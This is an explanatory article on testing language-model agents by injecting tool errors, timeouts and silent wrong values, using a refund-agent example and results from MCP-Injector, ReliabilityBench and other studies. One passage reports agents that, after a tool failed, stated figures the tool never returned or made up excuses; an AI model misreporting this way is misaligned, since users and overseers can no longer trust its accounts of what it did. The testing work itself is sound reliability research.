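# Replacing tool results with errors or wrong values to test language-model agents

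## What a tool result is and how it can be made to fail

A language-model agent is a large language model that works on a task by calling other programs, known as tools, such as a search engine, a company database, a payment service, or a calculator. Tools let the agent look things up and take actions as well as write. Apart from what users type, almost everything the agent learns during a task comes from the data its tools return, and those data are sometimes missing or wrong. Services crash, connections drop, and a database can return last week's figure with no sign of an error. Researchers and developers therefore test agents by deliberately replacing tool results with errors or wrong values and recording whether the agent tries again, gives up, reports the problem, or continues with the bad data.

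### The loop between model and tool

A language model only produces text, so to use a tool it writes a *tool call*, a request in a fixed format that names the tool and supplies its inputs. Ordinary software reads the request, runs the program and adds the output to the conversation as the *tool result*. The model then reads the updated conversation and writes either another call or a final answer. *How tool use works*, developer documentation for Anthropic's Claude models, describes this as a loop that repeats as long as the model keeps making tool calls.

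In the format described in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a call to a weather tool has an identifier, the tool's name and an input such as "San Francisco, CA". The result has the same identifier and some content, such as "15 degrees". It can also have a flag, `is_error`, which the developer's code sets to true when the tool breaks. The content is optional, so a result without any is still valid.

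The model receives a description of each tool and the text the tool returns, but not the code that produced it. The text "15 degrees" is the same whether a thermometer measured the temperature this morning, a cache kept the figure from January, or a tester typed it in. The tests work because changing this text changes the information the agent acts on. An *interception layer*, code placed between the agent and its tools, replaces the results.

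Some failures never reach the model. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting language models to tools, has two kinds of error. A tool execution error is an ordinary result with an error flag, while a protocol error is a problem with the request itself, such as a call to a tool that does not exist. The specification page, the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), advises client software to pass execution errors to the model so that the model can correct itself, and makes passing on protocol errors optional. A guide for programmers, the Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, goes further and says that protocol errors never reach the model. A tester who injects a protocol error may therefore test only the client software, not the model.

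### Fault injection

*Fault injection* means deliberately causing a failure under controlled conditions to see how a system responds. It comes from dependable computing, the study of computers that people must be able to rely on. *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer) describes engineers forcing false signals onto the pins of a chip, exposing processors to heavy-ion radiation and flipping bits in memory. Netflix applied the idea to live internet services and called it chaos engineering. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that shuts down the company's own servers at random, and experiments that compare users whose requests fail with a control group.

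Agent tests keep the control group in the form of a *clean run*, the same task with no fault in it. Kraishan (2026) points out in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* that engineers traditionally measured whether a system recovered, because conventional software has no awareness to measure. An agent writes down its interpretation of the situation as it works, so a tester can also check whether it noticed the fault.

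The same event can be called a "failure" or a "fault" depending on which system is being described. In the standard vocabulary of Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, the failure of one system is a fault for the system that depends on it. When an order database returns a wrong total, the wrong total is a failure of the database and a fault for the agent.

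### Loud and silent failures

A *loud failure* is one that the tool result marks with an error message, a status code or a flag. A *silent failure* is a well-formed result with wrong content and no error signal. Kraishan calls silent failures "quiet". *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls the two kinds "explicit" and "implicit", and gives a negative stock count caused by a late inventory update as an example of an implicit failure. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish "signaled" from "unsignaled" failures, but they use "silent failure" for a system that delivers no output at all. In work on agents, the term has come to mean nearly the reverse, a tool that delivers a normal-looking but false answer. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), an early study, uses it this way.

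Many failures fall between the two. A compound operation may do only part of its work while the server returns partial data with HTTP 200, the web's code for success. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) includes this case among its failure modes. A tool may also fail without the outer wrapper of its response showing the failure. In the experiments of *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), between 10 and 25% of the answers that agents gave after a tool had failed were dishonest, depending on the prompt. The agents either stated a figure that the tool had never returned or made up an excuse for not stating one. How often they did so depended almost entirely on whether the wrapper signalled the failure.

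A fault's name doesn't reliably indicate how loud the fault is. "Schema drift", a change in the format a tool uses, is loud in Kraishan's experiments because the tool rejects the call with an unknown-argument error. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026), which presents a workbench for testing agents, uses the same name for a renamed or missing field, and the agent passes if it detects the mismatch. It seems safer to classify a fault by the text the model reads.

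### One order, six failures

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent has one tool that looks up orders and another that pays refunds. A customer asks for a refund after returning everything in order 1042, a lamp at 50.00 and a rug at 30.00, so the correct refund is 80.00. The lookup tool returns the order data as JSON, a common text format for structured data. A tester can replace the true result in at least six ways.

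| Version | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| True result | `{"order": 1042, "items": [{"name": "lamp", "price": 50.00}, {"name": "rug", "price": 30.00}], "total": 80.00}` |
| Service error | `503 Service Unavailable`, with the error flag set |
| Timeout | `Request timed out after 30 seconds`, with the error flag set |
| JSON cut off midway | `{"order": 1042, "items": [{"name": "lamp", "price": 50.00}, {"na` |
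| Empty list | `[]` |
| Wrong total beside the items | `{"order": 1042, "items": [{"name": "lamp", "price": 50.00}, {"name": "rug", "price": 30.00}], "total": 48.00}` |
| Wrong total alone | `{"order": 1042, "total": 48.00}` |

**Service error.** A 503 means that a server temporarily cannot take requests, so the agent should retry. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) separates transient errors, such as a dropped connection or a rate limit, from fixable ones, where the message identifies a value to change. Repeating the identical call makes sense only for transient errors, and stops making sense if the 503 keeps coming back. Zhu and colleagues expect an agent that meets a permanent fault to switch to another tool, or to stop gracefully if there is none. For the refund agent, this means telling the customer that the lookup is down, without giving a sum. Mazumder and Lia pass an agent only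 if it reports the error and does not invent a value.

After a **timeout**, the client has stopped waiting and the agent can't tell what the server did. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* describes timeouts that arrive after the server has begun or even finished the action. The agent should wait a little and retry a lookup, since reading an order twice changes nothing. But a hasty retry of a refund could pay the customer twice, for a total of 160.00, so a competent agent first checks whether the money has already gone out.

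**The JSON is cut off midway.** There is no error message, but the text stops in the middle of a word. The agent should fetch the order again, or ask for it in smaller pieces if the tool allows that. The lamp's price is still readable, so an agent could refund 50.00 based on that, or make up a likely second item. Whether the model sees an explicit error depends on the software around it. The Model Context Protocol recommends that clients check structured results against the format the tool has declared, and a client that does so can catch the broken text and give the model an error instead. Without such a check, the model has to notice the break itself. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) counts malformed output among the explicit failures, together with timeouts.

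An **empty list** is valid JSON, and it may be correct, since the customer may have mistyped the order number. But the customer has just sent back a lamp and a rug, so an order presumably existed. The agent has to find out whether the shop has no record of the order or this one search missed it, and it can do that by confirming the number or searching under the customer's email address. Mazumder and Lia require the agent to treat an empty result as an absence of data, not as a negative finding. The agent can therefore say "I could not find that order", but not "You never placed an order with us".

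**Wrong total beside the items.** Every field is present and has the right type, so the result passes a format check. The total has dropped by 40%, from 80.00 to 48.00, which is within the 20–60% range that Kraishan used when altering numbers to create silent failures. The item prices still add up to 80.00. They are *counterevidence*, information visible to the agent that can contradict the false value. The agent should compare the total with the prices and hold the payment if they differ. The difference does not prove which figure is wrong, since a voucher for 32.00 would also explain it, but the payment record would settle the question. A tester who wants a clear verdict can also rule out a voucher beforehand, for instance by defining the total in the tool's description as the sum of the item prices.

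Incorrect arithmetic is only one sign that a value is wrong. Kraishan mentions a fuel level higher than the tank can hold, a list that is shorter than it was a moment ago, and a stock symbol that does not match the company in the request. The agent needs to know the tank's capacity to catch the first, and must compare the new result with an earlier one to catch the second.

If the tool returns only the wrong total, without the items, the agent can't check it by adding up prices, and 48.00 is an ordinary price for an order. The agent can only look elsewhere, in the payment record, the confirmation email, or the customer's message if it mentions what the order cost. Sun and colleagues list cues of this sort, including conflicting evidence from two tools and predictions that change between attempts. Each check requires another call, which is easier to justify before paying out money than for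 a weather report. Whether the agent has any way to find the correct value depends on how the tester built the task. If it has none, it has done nothing wrong by believing the tool.

### Seeing a problem and responding to it

Sun and colleagues divide the handling of a tool failure into three steps: detecting it, finding its source, and planning a recovery. They think an explicit error signal can remove the difficulty from all three, and the best error messages do. In an example from the Model Context Protocol, a request for a note that does not exist returns an error listing the notes that do, so the model only needs to pick one. A bare 503 shows only that there is a problem, and the agent must still decide whether to retry, switch tools or give up. A loud failure therefore tests how an agent responds to a problem it already knows about, while a silent failure tests whether the agent notices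 the problem and, only if it does, how it responds.

The experiments suggest that these are separate abilities. Kraishan ran 1,920 trials with six models, which treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error and 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. The models also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded, so the 58.8% figure overstates how often they caught the wrong value. The errors were a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. Each calls for a different response, but their detection rates were within one percentage point of one another, so the agents were evidently picking up the error message.

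*PlanBench-XL* (2026), a test of long tasks with large collections of tools, tracked what agents did with failed results. Agents used the returned value in a later call in 42.2% of implicit failures, but never did so when the failure was explicit. They still did not always recover from explicit errors. Some kept searching for tools that could process the output the failed call should have produced.

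A score that records only whether the task succeeded does not distinguish between these cases. A refund agent fails the task whether it gives up at the first 503 or pays out 48.00 instead of the full 80.00. Kraishan argues that the two failures should not be lumped together because they need different fixes. Automatic retries could help the agent that gave up, but not the one that paid 48.00, because its lookup returned no error to trigger a retry.

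## Building the layer that replaces results

To show the refund agent a total of 48.00, a tester needs code that intercepts the true order data and changes it before it reaches the model. The code can be short, but small decisions in it affect what the test measures. For instance, if the agent reads that a refund timed out, the tester has to know whether the money was paid.

### Where to put the layer

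The simplest place to put the layer is around the tool's own function. If a Python function called `get_order` looks up orders, the tester gives the agent a second function with the same name and inputs, which either runs the original or returns something else. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) wraps tools this way in four simulated settings, including travel booking and customer support. Kraishan works directly on an existing benchmark's Python objects, bypassing its official test program, so that a fault can be inserted only at a chosen step. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that checks a list of rules at set points, such as model calls and tool calls, and applies a fault when a rule matches. This leaves the agents' own workflow code unchanged.

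Wrapping requires access to the code that holds the tools. A tester without that access can use a proxy, a separate program that relays messages between the agent and its tools. This is much easier if all tools use the same message format, such as the one the Model Context Protocol (MCP) provides. In the architecture overview of the Model Context Protocol (2026), an AI application runs one *client* for each *server* it connects to, where a server is a program that offers tools or data. Clients and servers exchange messages in JSON-RPC, a format in which each request has an identifier, a method and parameters, and the reply carries the same identifier. A `tools/list` request returns each tool's name, description and input format. A `tools/call` request passes the model's tool call to the right server.

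A proxy acts as a server to the agent and as a client to the real server. Neither the agent nor the server needs any changes, so one proxy can test agents built with different frameworks. Mazumder and Lia's workbench, AgentCheck, works this way. So does MCP-Injector, which Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues built and tested on 1,350 runs in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026).

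The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a tool returning structured data repeat the same data as text, so the order total may appear twice in one result. If a proxy changes only the text, the structured copy still contains 80.00, and whether the agent sees the contradiction depends on which copy the application passes on. When a tool's function throws an exception, the official TypeScript library turns it into an ordinary result with the error flag set, and the exception's message becomes the text the model reads, as the Model Context Protocol guide to errors explains. A wrapper that throws an exception reading "injected fault 3" would therefore reveal the test to the model. MCP-Injector marks its altered responses with a header so that logging software can tell them from real failures, which is useful as long as the mark stays out of the model's conversation.

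### Whether to call the real tool

The layer can return a substitute result without running the tool, or run the tool and alter its output. Gupta's wrapper does both, depending on the fault. On each call, it uses a random number to select a fault or none. If a retry could clear the fault, the wrapper returns an error message without running the tool. For other faults, it runs the tool and modifies the response.

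When the layer replaces a result, it can either skip the tool or run it and discard the reply. The choice makes little difference for a lookup but matters a lot for an action. Suppose the refund tool "times out". A retry is correct if the layer skipped the tool, but pays the customer twice if the layer ran it. Only a record of what the layer did can show which happened. Gupta's rule bases the choice on whether a retry could succeed. In Gupta's list, a suspended account is a fault that no retry can clear, so the rule would run the tool for an account that is supposed to have no access. Whether the tool runs and whether a retry could succeed are separate matters, so it seems better to set them independently.

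The tester also needs a record of the tool's true state that does not depend on the agent or its software. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested the software that carries out an agent's calls, feeding it 96 stored model responses so that the model could not vary. The system that received the calls kept a list of every action that had taken effect, separate from the log of the software under test. In some trials, the reply was lost or delayed after the action had taken effect. The list showed that a basic setup then repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials. The full setup, which gave each action a fixed identity so that the receiving system could recognise a repeat, never repeated it.

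When the layer substitutes a wrong value, it should change only what the agent reads. Kraishan's layer alters the result the agent receives but leaves the environment exactly as a normal call would have. If the layer also wrote 48.00 into the order database, 48.00 would become the true total, and the agent would be right to refund it. The agent would also lose its chance to find the mistake, because a second tool reading the same database would confirm the wrong figure. A tester who scores the final state of the database would then blame the agent for a change the layer made.

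If the layer makes up a new wrong number each time the agent repeats a call, the agent may read 48.00 the first time and 61.00 the second, and the disagreement exposes the fault. That is a reasonable way to test how the agent handles an erratic tool. To imitate an outdated cache, though, the layer should store its first wrong answer and return it on every repeat.

AgentCheck takes a third approach, replaying recorded results. It first runs the agent on the real tools and stores each response under the tool's name, its arguments and the position of the call. In the second run, it replays the stored responses but changes exactly one. If the agent then departs from its earlier path and makes a call with no stored response, the call goes to the live tool. This keeps everything before the fault the same in both runs, but the live system still contains any changes the agent made in the first run.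 If the agent paid the refund in the first run, it could check the payment record in the second and find a refund that it never made in that run. Testers who use replay with tools that change the live system therefore have to reset it between runs. Mazumder and Lia avoid this problem in their own comparison of agents by using a fixed set of responses.

### Choosing which calls fail

Many layers choose at random which results to replace. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* sets a probability of failure, between 0 and 0.5, for every step at which a tool could fail. Longer tasks therefore tend to have more faults. At a probability of 0.2, a task with three such steps has a 49% chance of at least one fault (1 − 0.8³), and a task with ten steps has an 89% chance. An agent that double-checks its work also tends to get more faults because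 it makes more calls, and a tester could mistake this for fragility.

To make random faults repeatable, testers use a *seed*, a starting number from which a random generator always produces the same sequence. A seed alone doesn't guarantee that two agents get the same faults. If the layer takes the next number in the sequence at every call, one extra call early in a run shifts all the later faults by one place. The layer can avoid this by computing each decision from a description of the call. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) requires its faults to depend on the task, the tool's name, the position of the call and a seed, so that they stay the same when the tester adds a hint to the prompt. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators* uses a similar list but includes the method under test. A tester who wants to give two methods identical faults should leave that out. The rules in *ToolMisuseBench*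 (2026) can target a particular tool, its nth call or a pattern in the arguments, with or without a random element.

The alternative to random faults is to write the false responses in advance, as Zhu and colleagues do, with one fixed response for each task and type of failure. Every model then receives the same text, so differences between models can't be due to which faults were randomly chosen. This design is better for comparing agents on one kind of failure. Random faults are suited to estimating how an agent would perform under a mixture of problems.

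Neither design ensures that the agent encounters the fault. Kraishan remarks that a fault on a tool the agent never calls "is not a fault at all". If the refund tool is broken but the agent never tries to pay a refund, the run is a clean run labelled as faulty, and including it makes the agent look more robust than it is. Kraishan's faults fired in 71% to 99% of trials, depending on the type of fault, and the analysis excludes the other trials. The drawback is that the remaining trials are those in which the agent chose to call the broken tool, and two agents may differ in how often they do that. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by attaching the fault to a group of interchangeable tools, so that whichever one the agent calls first fails.

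An injected fault can also have no effect. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) redirects some calls to the wrong tool, and requires that tool to behave differently from the right one. Altered values must matter to the task too, since dropping an item from a list changes nothing if the task doesn't need that item.

### Checking the layer before the experiment

A mistake in the layer can look like a mistake by the agent. Kraishan therefore runs a self-test on every task before collecting any data. It checks that clean runs contain no faults and that each fault fires exactly once, at or after its intended step. It also checks that an altered value differs from the original but has the same type, that the environment's state is unaffected, and that repeating the same inputs produces the same fault. Mazumder and Lia confirmed that their faults took effect in all 120 test scenarios, then reran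 36 of them with the same stored responses and got identical verdicts.

Checks like these can miss misplaced faults. Kraishan meant to place faults around the middle of each task, but calculated the middle from the number of user messages, and an agent can make several calls per message. The median fault hit the third call, while the reference solutions had a median of seven calls. Timeouts and wrong values typically came at step 2, and missing tools and renamed parameters at step 5, so comparing these groups partly means comparing early faults with late ones.

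The log should record each fault as it happens, with the original result beside the replacement. Xu saw the need for this after the first round of trials produced no direct evidence of whether a reply had been lost or only delayed. Xu then ran a new set of trials with a record of each fault, rather than assuming that the faults had worked.

The layer may affect the agent even when it injects nothing, for instance by slowing down calls or reformatting results. A *pass-through control* measures this. The tester runs the agent with the layer forwarding everything unchanged, and compares the outcomes with those of runs without the layer. If the outcomes agree, the pass-through runs can serve as the clean runs.

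### How MCP-Injector works

MCP-Injector handles every tool call in four stages. It *observes* the tool's name, the arguments and the context. It *decides* on a fault, using a list of possible faults, a seeded random stream and any fault already in progress. It then *acts*: it either forwards the call, perhaps altering the reply, or answers the call itself. Finally, it *records* what it did in a log. Six of its seven operators produce faults, and the seventh, a null operator, forwards everything unchanged as the pass-through control.

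| Operator | Effect on the tool result | Share of the fault mix |
|---|---|---|
| Minor mistake | Changes one character in about 8% of the words | 1.4% |
| Incorrect output | Replaces about 35% of the words with random values of the same type | 13.7% |
| Invalid output | Converts the result to a type the tool's format does not allow | 4.0% |
| Explicit error | Returns an error message | 71.2% |
| Delayed response | Holds the result back for 30 seconds | 1.5% |
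| Silent drop | Never replies | 8.2% |

A silent drop is not a silent failure, despite its name, because no result arrives. Incorrect output is the closest match, though a rather crude one. Replacing a third of the words in the result for order 1042 could change the order number, an item's name and a price at once, which is easier to notice than a single wrong total. Iannillo and colleagues kept the proportion well below 100% because completely garbled text would often fail to parse as JSON, making it invalid output instead.

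Each fault has one of three schedules. A *permanent* fault affects every call once it starts. A *transient* fault affects only one call. The proxy keeps an *intermittent* fault active for a random number of calls, and the fault affects each of those calls with a given probability.

The formula for that probability assumes a tool that alternates between working and broken phases. If a working tool breaks with probability *a* at each call, and a broken one recovers with probability *d*, the tool is broken on a fraction *a*/(*a* + *d*) of calls in the long run. Iannillo and colleagues set this fraction to the intermittent share of the intermittent and permanent failures in bug reports, and fixed *d* at 0.3 by hand. For delays, they had 51 intermittent and 157 permanent reports, which gives *a* = 0.3 × 51/157, or about 0.098. The tool is therefore slow on roughly a quarter of calls.

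However, the released program uses the numbers differently. It keeps an intermittent fault active for 4.3 calls on average and triggers it on each of those calls with probability *a*. A delay therefore occurs on only about 10% of those calls, or an average of 0.42 times per episode. Explicit errors occur about 0.1 times per episode on average, so most episodes of intermittent errors produce no error.

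### Where the fault mix comes from

The shares in the table come from public bug reports. In September 2025, Iannillo and colleagues collected 1,774 open-source repositories of MCP servers and downloaded their issue and pull-request threads. Filtering left 57,240 threads, which GPT-4o sorted by type of failure and by persistence. Two researchers labelled a sample of 117 threads by hand, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement was high (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.93 for type of failure and 0.80 for persistence).

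Most of the threads (42,411) did not describe a failure. The failure mix is based on the 13,824 threads with both a clear type and a clear persistence. MCP-Injector draws each combination of type and persistence in proportion to its count, so permanent explicit errors, with 9,075 threads, make up 65.6% of draws. Across all types, 91.3% of draws are permanent failures, 8.0% are intermittent and 0.75% are transient.

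These figures reflect what people report rather than how often tools fail. A developer whose request times out once and works on the second try has little reason to open an issue. Silent failures are probably under-reported too, because someone has to notice a wrong value before reporting it. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge the bias towards persistent bugs and call their mix a stress profile. They find some support for its shape in a study of 520 software faults from 18 space missions, of which 61.4% were reliably reproducible, though that is still well below 91%.

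### The 1,350 runs

For the experiment, Iannillo and colleagues used an existing benchmark, MCP-Bench, to generate 25 tasks, each with its own MCP server. They tested two freely downloadable OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, which have about 20 and 120 billion parameters. Each model ran in three agent frameworks: the OpenAI Agents SDK, LangChain, and MCP-Bench's own loop, which makes a new plan in every round. Each combination of task, model and framework ran three times without the proxy, three times with the proxy passing everything through, and three times with the fault mix. This made 1,350 runs, 450 of them with the fault mix. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 10.

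In the pass-through control, none of 18 comparisons between runs with and without the proxy showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests, and the largest gap in average score was 0.55 points. The smaller model in MCP-Bench's loop scored 0.27 to 0.45 points lower through the proxy, so a small effect is possible there. The proxy added an estimated 0.1 to 0.5 seconds to each call.

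With faults, the average task-completion score fell 60%, from 8.08 to 3.23. Runs that crashed or ran out of time counted as zero, but there were few of those. Most agents finished but submitted a poor answer. Among the runs that finished both with and without faults, the score still fell from 8.26 to 3.53.

The way permanent faults work in this experiment makes a drop of this size less surprising. MCP-Injector draws a fault at the first tool call of a run, and every fault on its list applies to all tools. When it draws a permanent error, as it does about two times in three, every tool returns an error for the whole run, so neither retrying nor switching tools can help. The best an agent can do is report the problem, and the grading gives no credit for that. In a task with map data, one agent explained that it could not use the search tool and offered to try another approach, and it scored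 0 on every measure. So the figure of 3.23 mostly measures how much of a tool-dependent task an agent can still do without working tools. It is much weaker evidence of whether an agent can recover when recovery is possible.

Gupta's results suggest that the mix of faults matters a lot. Many of the faults in that study clear on a retry, and at a fault intensity of 0.2 per call, they reduced reliability by 7.5% for a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and tool calls. The two studies used different tasks and scores, so their results can only be compared roughly.

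The overall score also cannot be attributed to any one type of fault. Explicit errors make up 71.2% of the mix, and other faults make up 28.8%. If runs with explicit errors averaged 1.5 and the rest averaged 7.5, the overall score would be 3.23. Averages of 4.0 and 1.33 would give the same score, but explicit errors would then be the less harmful group. The experiment provides little evidence about temporary faults either, because only 9 of the 1,905 faults that fired were transient or intermittent.

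In 55 of the 450 fault runs (12.2%), no fault fired. In 29 of these the agent never called a tool, and in the other 26 the proxy had drawn an intermittent fault that never fired. The 55 runs averaged 6.93, against 2.72 for runs with at least one fault, and excluding them increases the drop from 60% to 67%. The larger figure isn't necessarily more accurate, because in many of these runs the agent chose not to use tools. One agent converted a series of units from memory and scored 9.3 for completing the task but 1.2 for its use of tools. Iannillo and colleagues found that agents also skipped tools in clean runs, at nearly the same rate.

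The agents' behaviour changed the mix of faults in another way. Permanent incorrect output was meant to be 12.5% of draws but made up 28.9% of the faults that fired. Some of this was chance, since the proxy drew it in 74 runs instead of the expected 53. But agents also kept calling tools whose wrong output looked like success. They met an average of 7.5 faults per run in this condition, compared with 4.2 when the tools returned permanent errors.

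### Model size and framework

The data show no clear difference between the larger and smaller models in how well they coped with faults. Iannillo and colleagues divided each run's score under faults by its score without them, and the difference between the models in this ratio was −0.009 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to 0.37). A ratio of 1 means that faults did no harm, so the interval is wide enough that either model could have a considerable advantage. The larger model finished fewer of its fault runs (91.1% against 95.6%), but about half of that gap was also present without faults. When it finished, its answers scored a little higher (3.68 against 3.26).

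It is safer to conclude that scale showed no clear benefit than to accept the claim in the paper's subtitle that it "does not purchase fault tolerance". Both models come from one family and scored almost the same on the clean tasks, so these tasks hardly separate them. Most runs also offered no working tool, so a more capable model had little opportunity to find a way around the fault.

The framework may matter more. Agents lost the fewest points with LangChain. They lost 0.93 more with MCP-Bench's loop and 0.84 more with the OpenAI framework, though only the first difference was statistically significant, and barely (p = 0.048). MCP-Bench's loop also makes far more calls and encountered 8.6 faults per run, compared with 2.3 for LangChain and 1.8 for OpenAI, so it is hard to tell whether it handles errors worse or just encounters more of them. Iannillo and colleagues treat the effect as suggestive.

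The frameworks differed more clearly in what the agents did right after a fault. In MCP-Bench's loop, 68% of faults led to a call to a different tool, 21% to a retry and 11% to a final answer. In the other two frameworks, the most common response was to stop calling tools and answer, which happened after 44% of faults in LangChain and 49% in OpenAI. One reason is that MCP-Bench's planner has to decide explicitly in each round whether to continue, while the other two loops stop as soon as the model writes a message without a tool call.

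MCP-Bench's loop also makes the model write out its reasoning before each round of calls. In the traces Iannillo and colleagues examined from the larger model, the model never identified a fault as permanent. It usually attributed the fault to its own mistake in a parameter or the format, then repeated the call with a small change or tried a similar tool, which was also broken under a permanent fault.

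## Returning errors, timeouts and unavailable tools

When a tool call fails, an agent has to judge whether retrying can help, and error messages often contain the information it needs. Web services put much of this information in a three-digit status code. A tester who injects an error chooses the code and then has to make the tool behave as the code implies.

### Temporary and lasting errors

HTTP error codes from 400 to 499 indicate a problem with the request, and those from 500 to 599 indicate a problem with the server. The range does not show whether a retry can work. Within the 400 to 499 range, a 429 error often clears within a minute, but a 410 almost never does.

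| Code | Meaning | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| 429 Too Many Requests | The client has exceeded a usage limit | Wait, then retry a limited number of times |
| 503 Service Unavailable | The server is overloaded or down for maintenance | Wait and retry a few times, then switch tools or stop |
| 403 Forbidden | The server refuses the request | Do not repeat it; use another permitted tool or report the refusal |
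| 404 Not Found | The server finds nothing at that address | Check the identifier, then try another source or stop |
| 410 Gone | The resource no longer exists, probably for good | Look for a replacement or stop |

A server can attach a waiting time to a 429 or a 503. Without one, programs commonly use *exponential backoff*, which doubles the pause after each failure, for example from one second to two and then four. They also stop after a fixed number of attempts, because each retry takes time and adds work for a server that may already be overloaded.

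Language models have no built-in way to wait. A model writes its next call as soon as the framework runs it again, so any pause must come from the framework or from a tool that sleeps. To test whether an agent waits, the tester has to provide a sleep tool and keep the fault active until the stated wait time has passed. If the fault clears on the second call no matter when that call is made, an agent that retries immediately does as well as one that waits.

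Lasting errors take more judgement. A 404 for order 1042 may mean the agent mistyped the number, but a 404 for every order suggests the service has moved. After a 403, the agent can ask for access or use another tool that it has permission to use. Getting the same data through someone else's login would be a security breach, so it doesn't count as a recovery.

When no valid route is left, the agent should stop and truthfully report what went wrong and what it has not done. The refund agent could write, "The order system refused my request, so I could not confirm the amount. I have not paid a refund." The test must count such a report as a pass. Otherwise, the best available behaviour will score no better than inventing a refund amount.

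A tester can also make a tool unavailable by deleting it from the list the model receives at the start. The model has no reason to call it, so this tests planning with fewer tools. If the tester removes the tool midway, while its description is still in the conversation, the model may call it and get an error. In both cases, the task must be solvable without the tool if the tester wants to see whether the agent can find another way to complete it.

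### Timeouts, delays and missing replies

A layer that replaces tool results can return "Request timed out after 30 seconds" instantly, because a timeout message is only text. The model then has to decide what to do.

To create a real delay, the layer holds back the correct result for 30 seconds and then delivers it. If the framework waits that long, the model receives an ordinary result and can't tell that it was late unless the conversation contains timestamps. The correct response is to use the result. If the framework waits only 10 seconds, the model gets a timeout message instead, and the real result may arrive after the agent has moved on. Delays also use up the time allowed for the task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) allows five minutes for each customer-service task, so ten 30-second delays would use all of it.

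If a tool never replies, the model can't respond, because it runs only when the framework gives it something new to read. A framework with a time limit eventually sends the model a timeout message. Without a limit, the run hangs until the tester's own software stops it. Real delays and missing replies therefore test the framework at least as much as the model.

### What the framework does before the model sees the error

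Frameworks also affect tests with ordinary error codes. Suppose the layer answers the first call to `get_order` with a 503 and all later calls with the true order. One framework catches the error, repeats the call and gives the model the order, so the model never receives the error. Another passes the 503 on, and the model gets the order only if it repeats the call. A third doesn't handle the error and crashes. A tester who checks only whether the refund arrived would credit the first agent's model with a recovery that the framework made, and would blame the third agent's model for a crash it could not prevent.

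The test measures different parts of the system depending on where the error-injecting layer sits. If it sits between the tool and the framework's retry code, the test covers the framework and the model together. If it sits between the retry code and the model, every injected error reaches the model. Both tests are useful, but the log should show which errors the model read.

Retries at the two levels also multiply. If the framework tries each call up to four times and the model does the same, a server that has just signaled that it is getting too many requests could get 16 more. Automatic retries can do damage when the call is an action rather than a lookup, as they did with the basic setup in Xu's tests.

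### A refund that goes through before the timeout

Suppose the refund agent has confirmed that the customer should get 80.00 for order 1042. It calls `pay_refund`, and the layer forwards the call. The payment service transfers the 80.00 and sends back a confirmation. The layer discards the confirmation and gives the model a timeout message.

If the agent calls `pay_refund` again, the service transfers another 80.00, and this time the confirmation arrives. The agent then tells the customer that it has refunded 80.00, although the customer has received 160.00. The error is visible only in the account, because the conversation shows one failed attempt followed by a successful one.

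The agent should read the account first. If it lists a refund of 80.00 for this order, the agent can confirm the payment and stop. If it lists nothing, the payment may have failed or may still be in progress, so the agent should wait and check again before paying. Some payment services accept an *idempotency key*, which identifies a repeated request as a repeat, like the fixed identities in Xu's full setup. With such a key, a retry is safe even if the first payment is still in progress. If the agent has neither a key nor a way to read the account, it should tell the customer that the status of the refund is unknown and pass the case to a person.

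The tester should also run a second version, in which the layer skips the payment but returns exactly the same message. The two versions separate three habits that a single version would confuse:

| What the agent does after the timeout | Total paid if the first payment went through | Total paid if it never ran |
|---|---|---|
| Pays again at once | 160.00 | 80.00 |
| Gives up | 80.00 | 0.00 |
| Reads the account, then pays only if necessary | 80.00 | 80.00 |

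An agent that always pays again looks perfect in the second version, where the refund didn't go through. An agent that always gives up leaves the right balance in the first version, where the refund did go through, although it may wrongly tell the customer that it failed.

### ReliabilityBench

The timeouts in Gupta's ReliabilityBench are all ones that an agent can safely fix by retrying, without checking whether the first call went through. The wrapper injects a timeout instead of running the tool, so the failed call can't have made a booking or payment.

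Gupta defines four fault levels, from 0 to 0.3, but tests only 0 and 0.2. The 0.2 level is configured to give each tool call a 17.5% chance of a fault. Half of these faults are timeouts and temporary rate limits, and the rest are partial responses, changed formats and outdated data. Only the 0.3 level includes a lasting error with a clear message, a rate limit that amounts to a suspended account, so the results don't show how agents handle this error.

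The experiment used 20 tasks, five in each of four simulated settings, and two models that were several generations old by late 2026, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. A program checked the final state of each simulated system, for example whether the right passenger had a confirmed seat on the cheapest flight. To compare types of fault, Gupta ran every task twice with each of two agent designs, which makes 80 runs per condition:

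| Faults at the 0.2 level | Runs passed, of 80 | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 79 | 98.75% |
| Partial responses only | 78 | 97.50% |
| Mixed faults | 77 | 96.25% |
| Rate limits only | 75 | 93.75% |

Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm and that agents struggle with waiting and retrying, but the best and worst conditions differ by only four runs. By Fisher's exact test, the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance is about 0.21, and that figure assumes that repeated runs of the same 20 tasks are independent. Rate limits and mixed faults differ by only two runs, so there is little reason to accept Gupta's suggestion that a variety of faults helps agents adapt.

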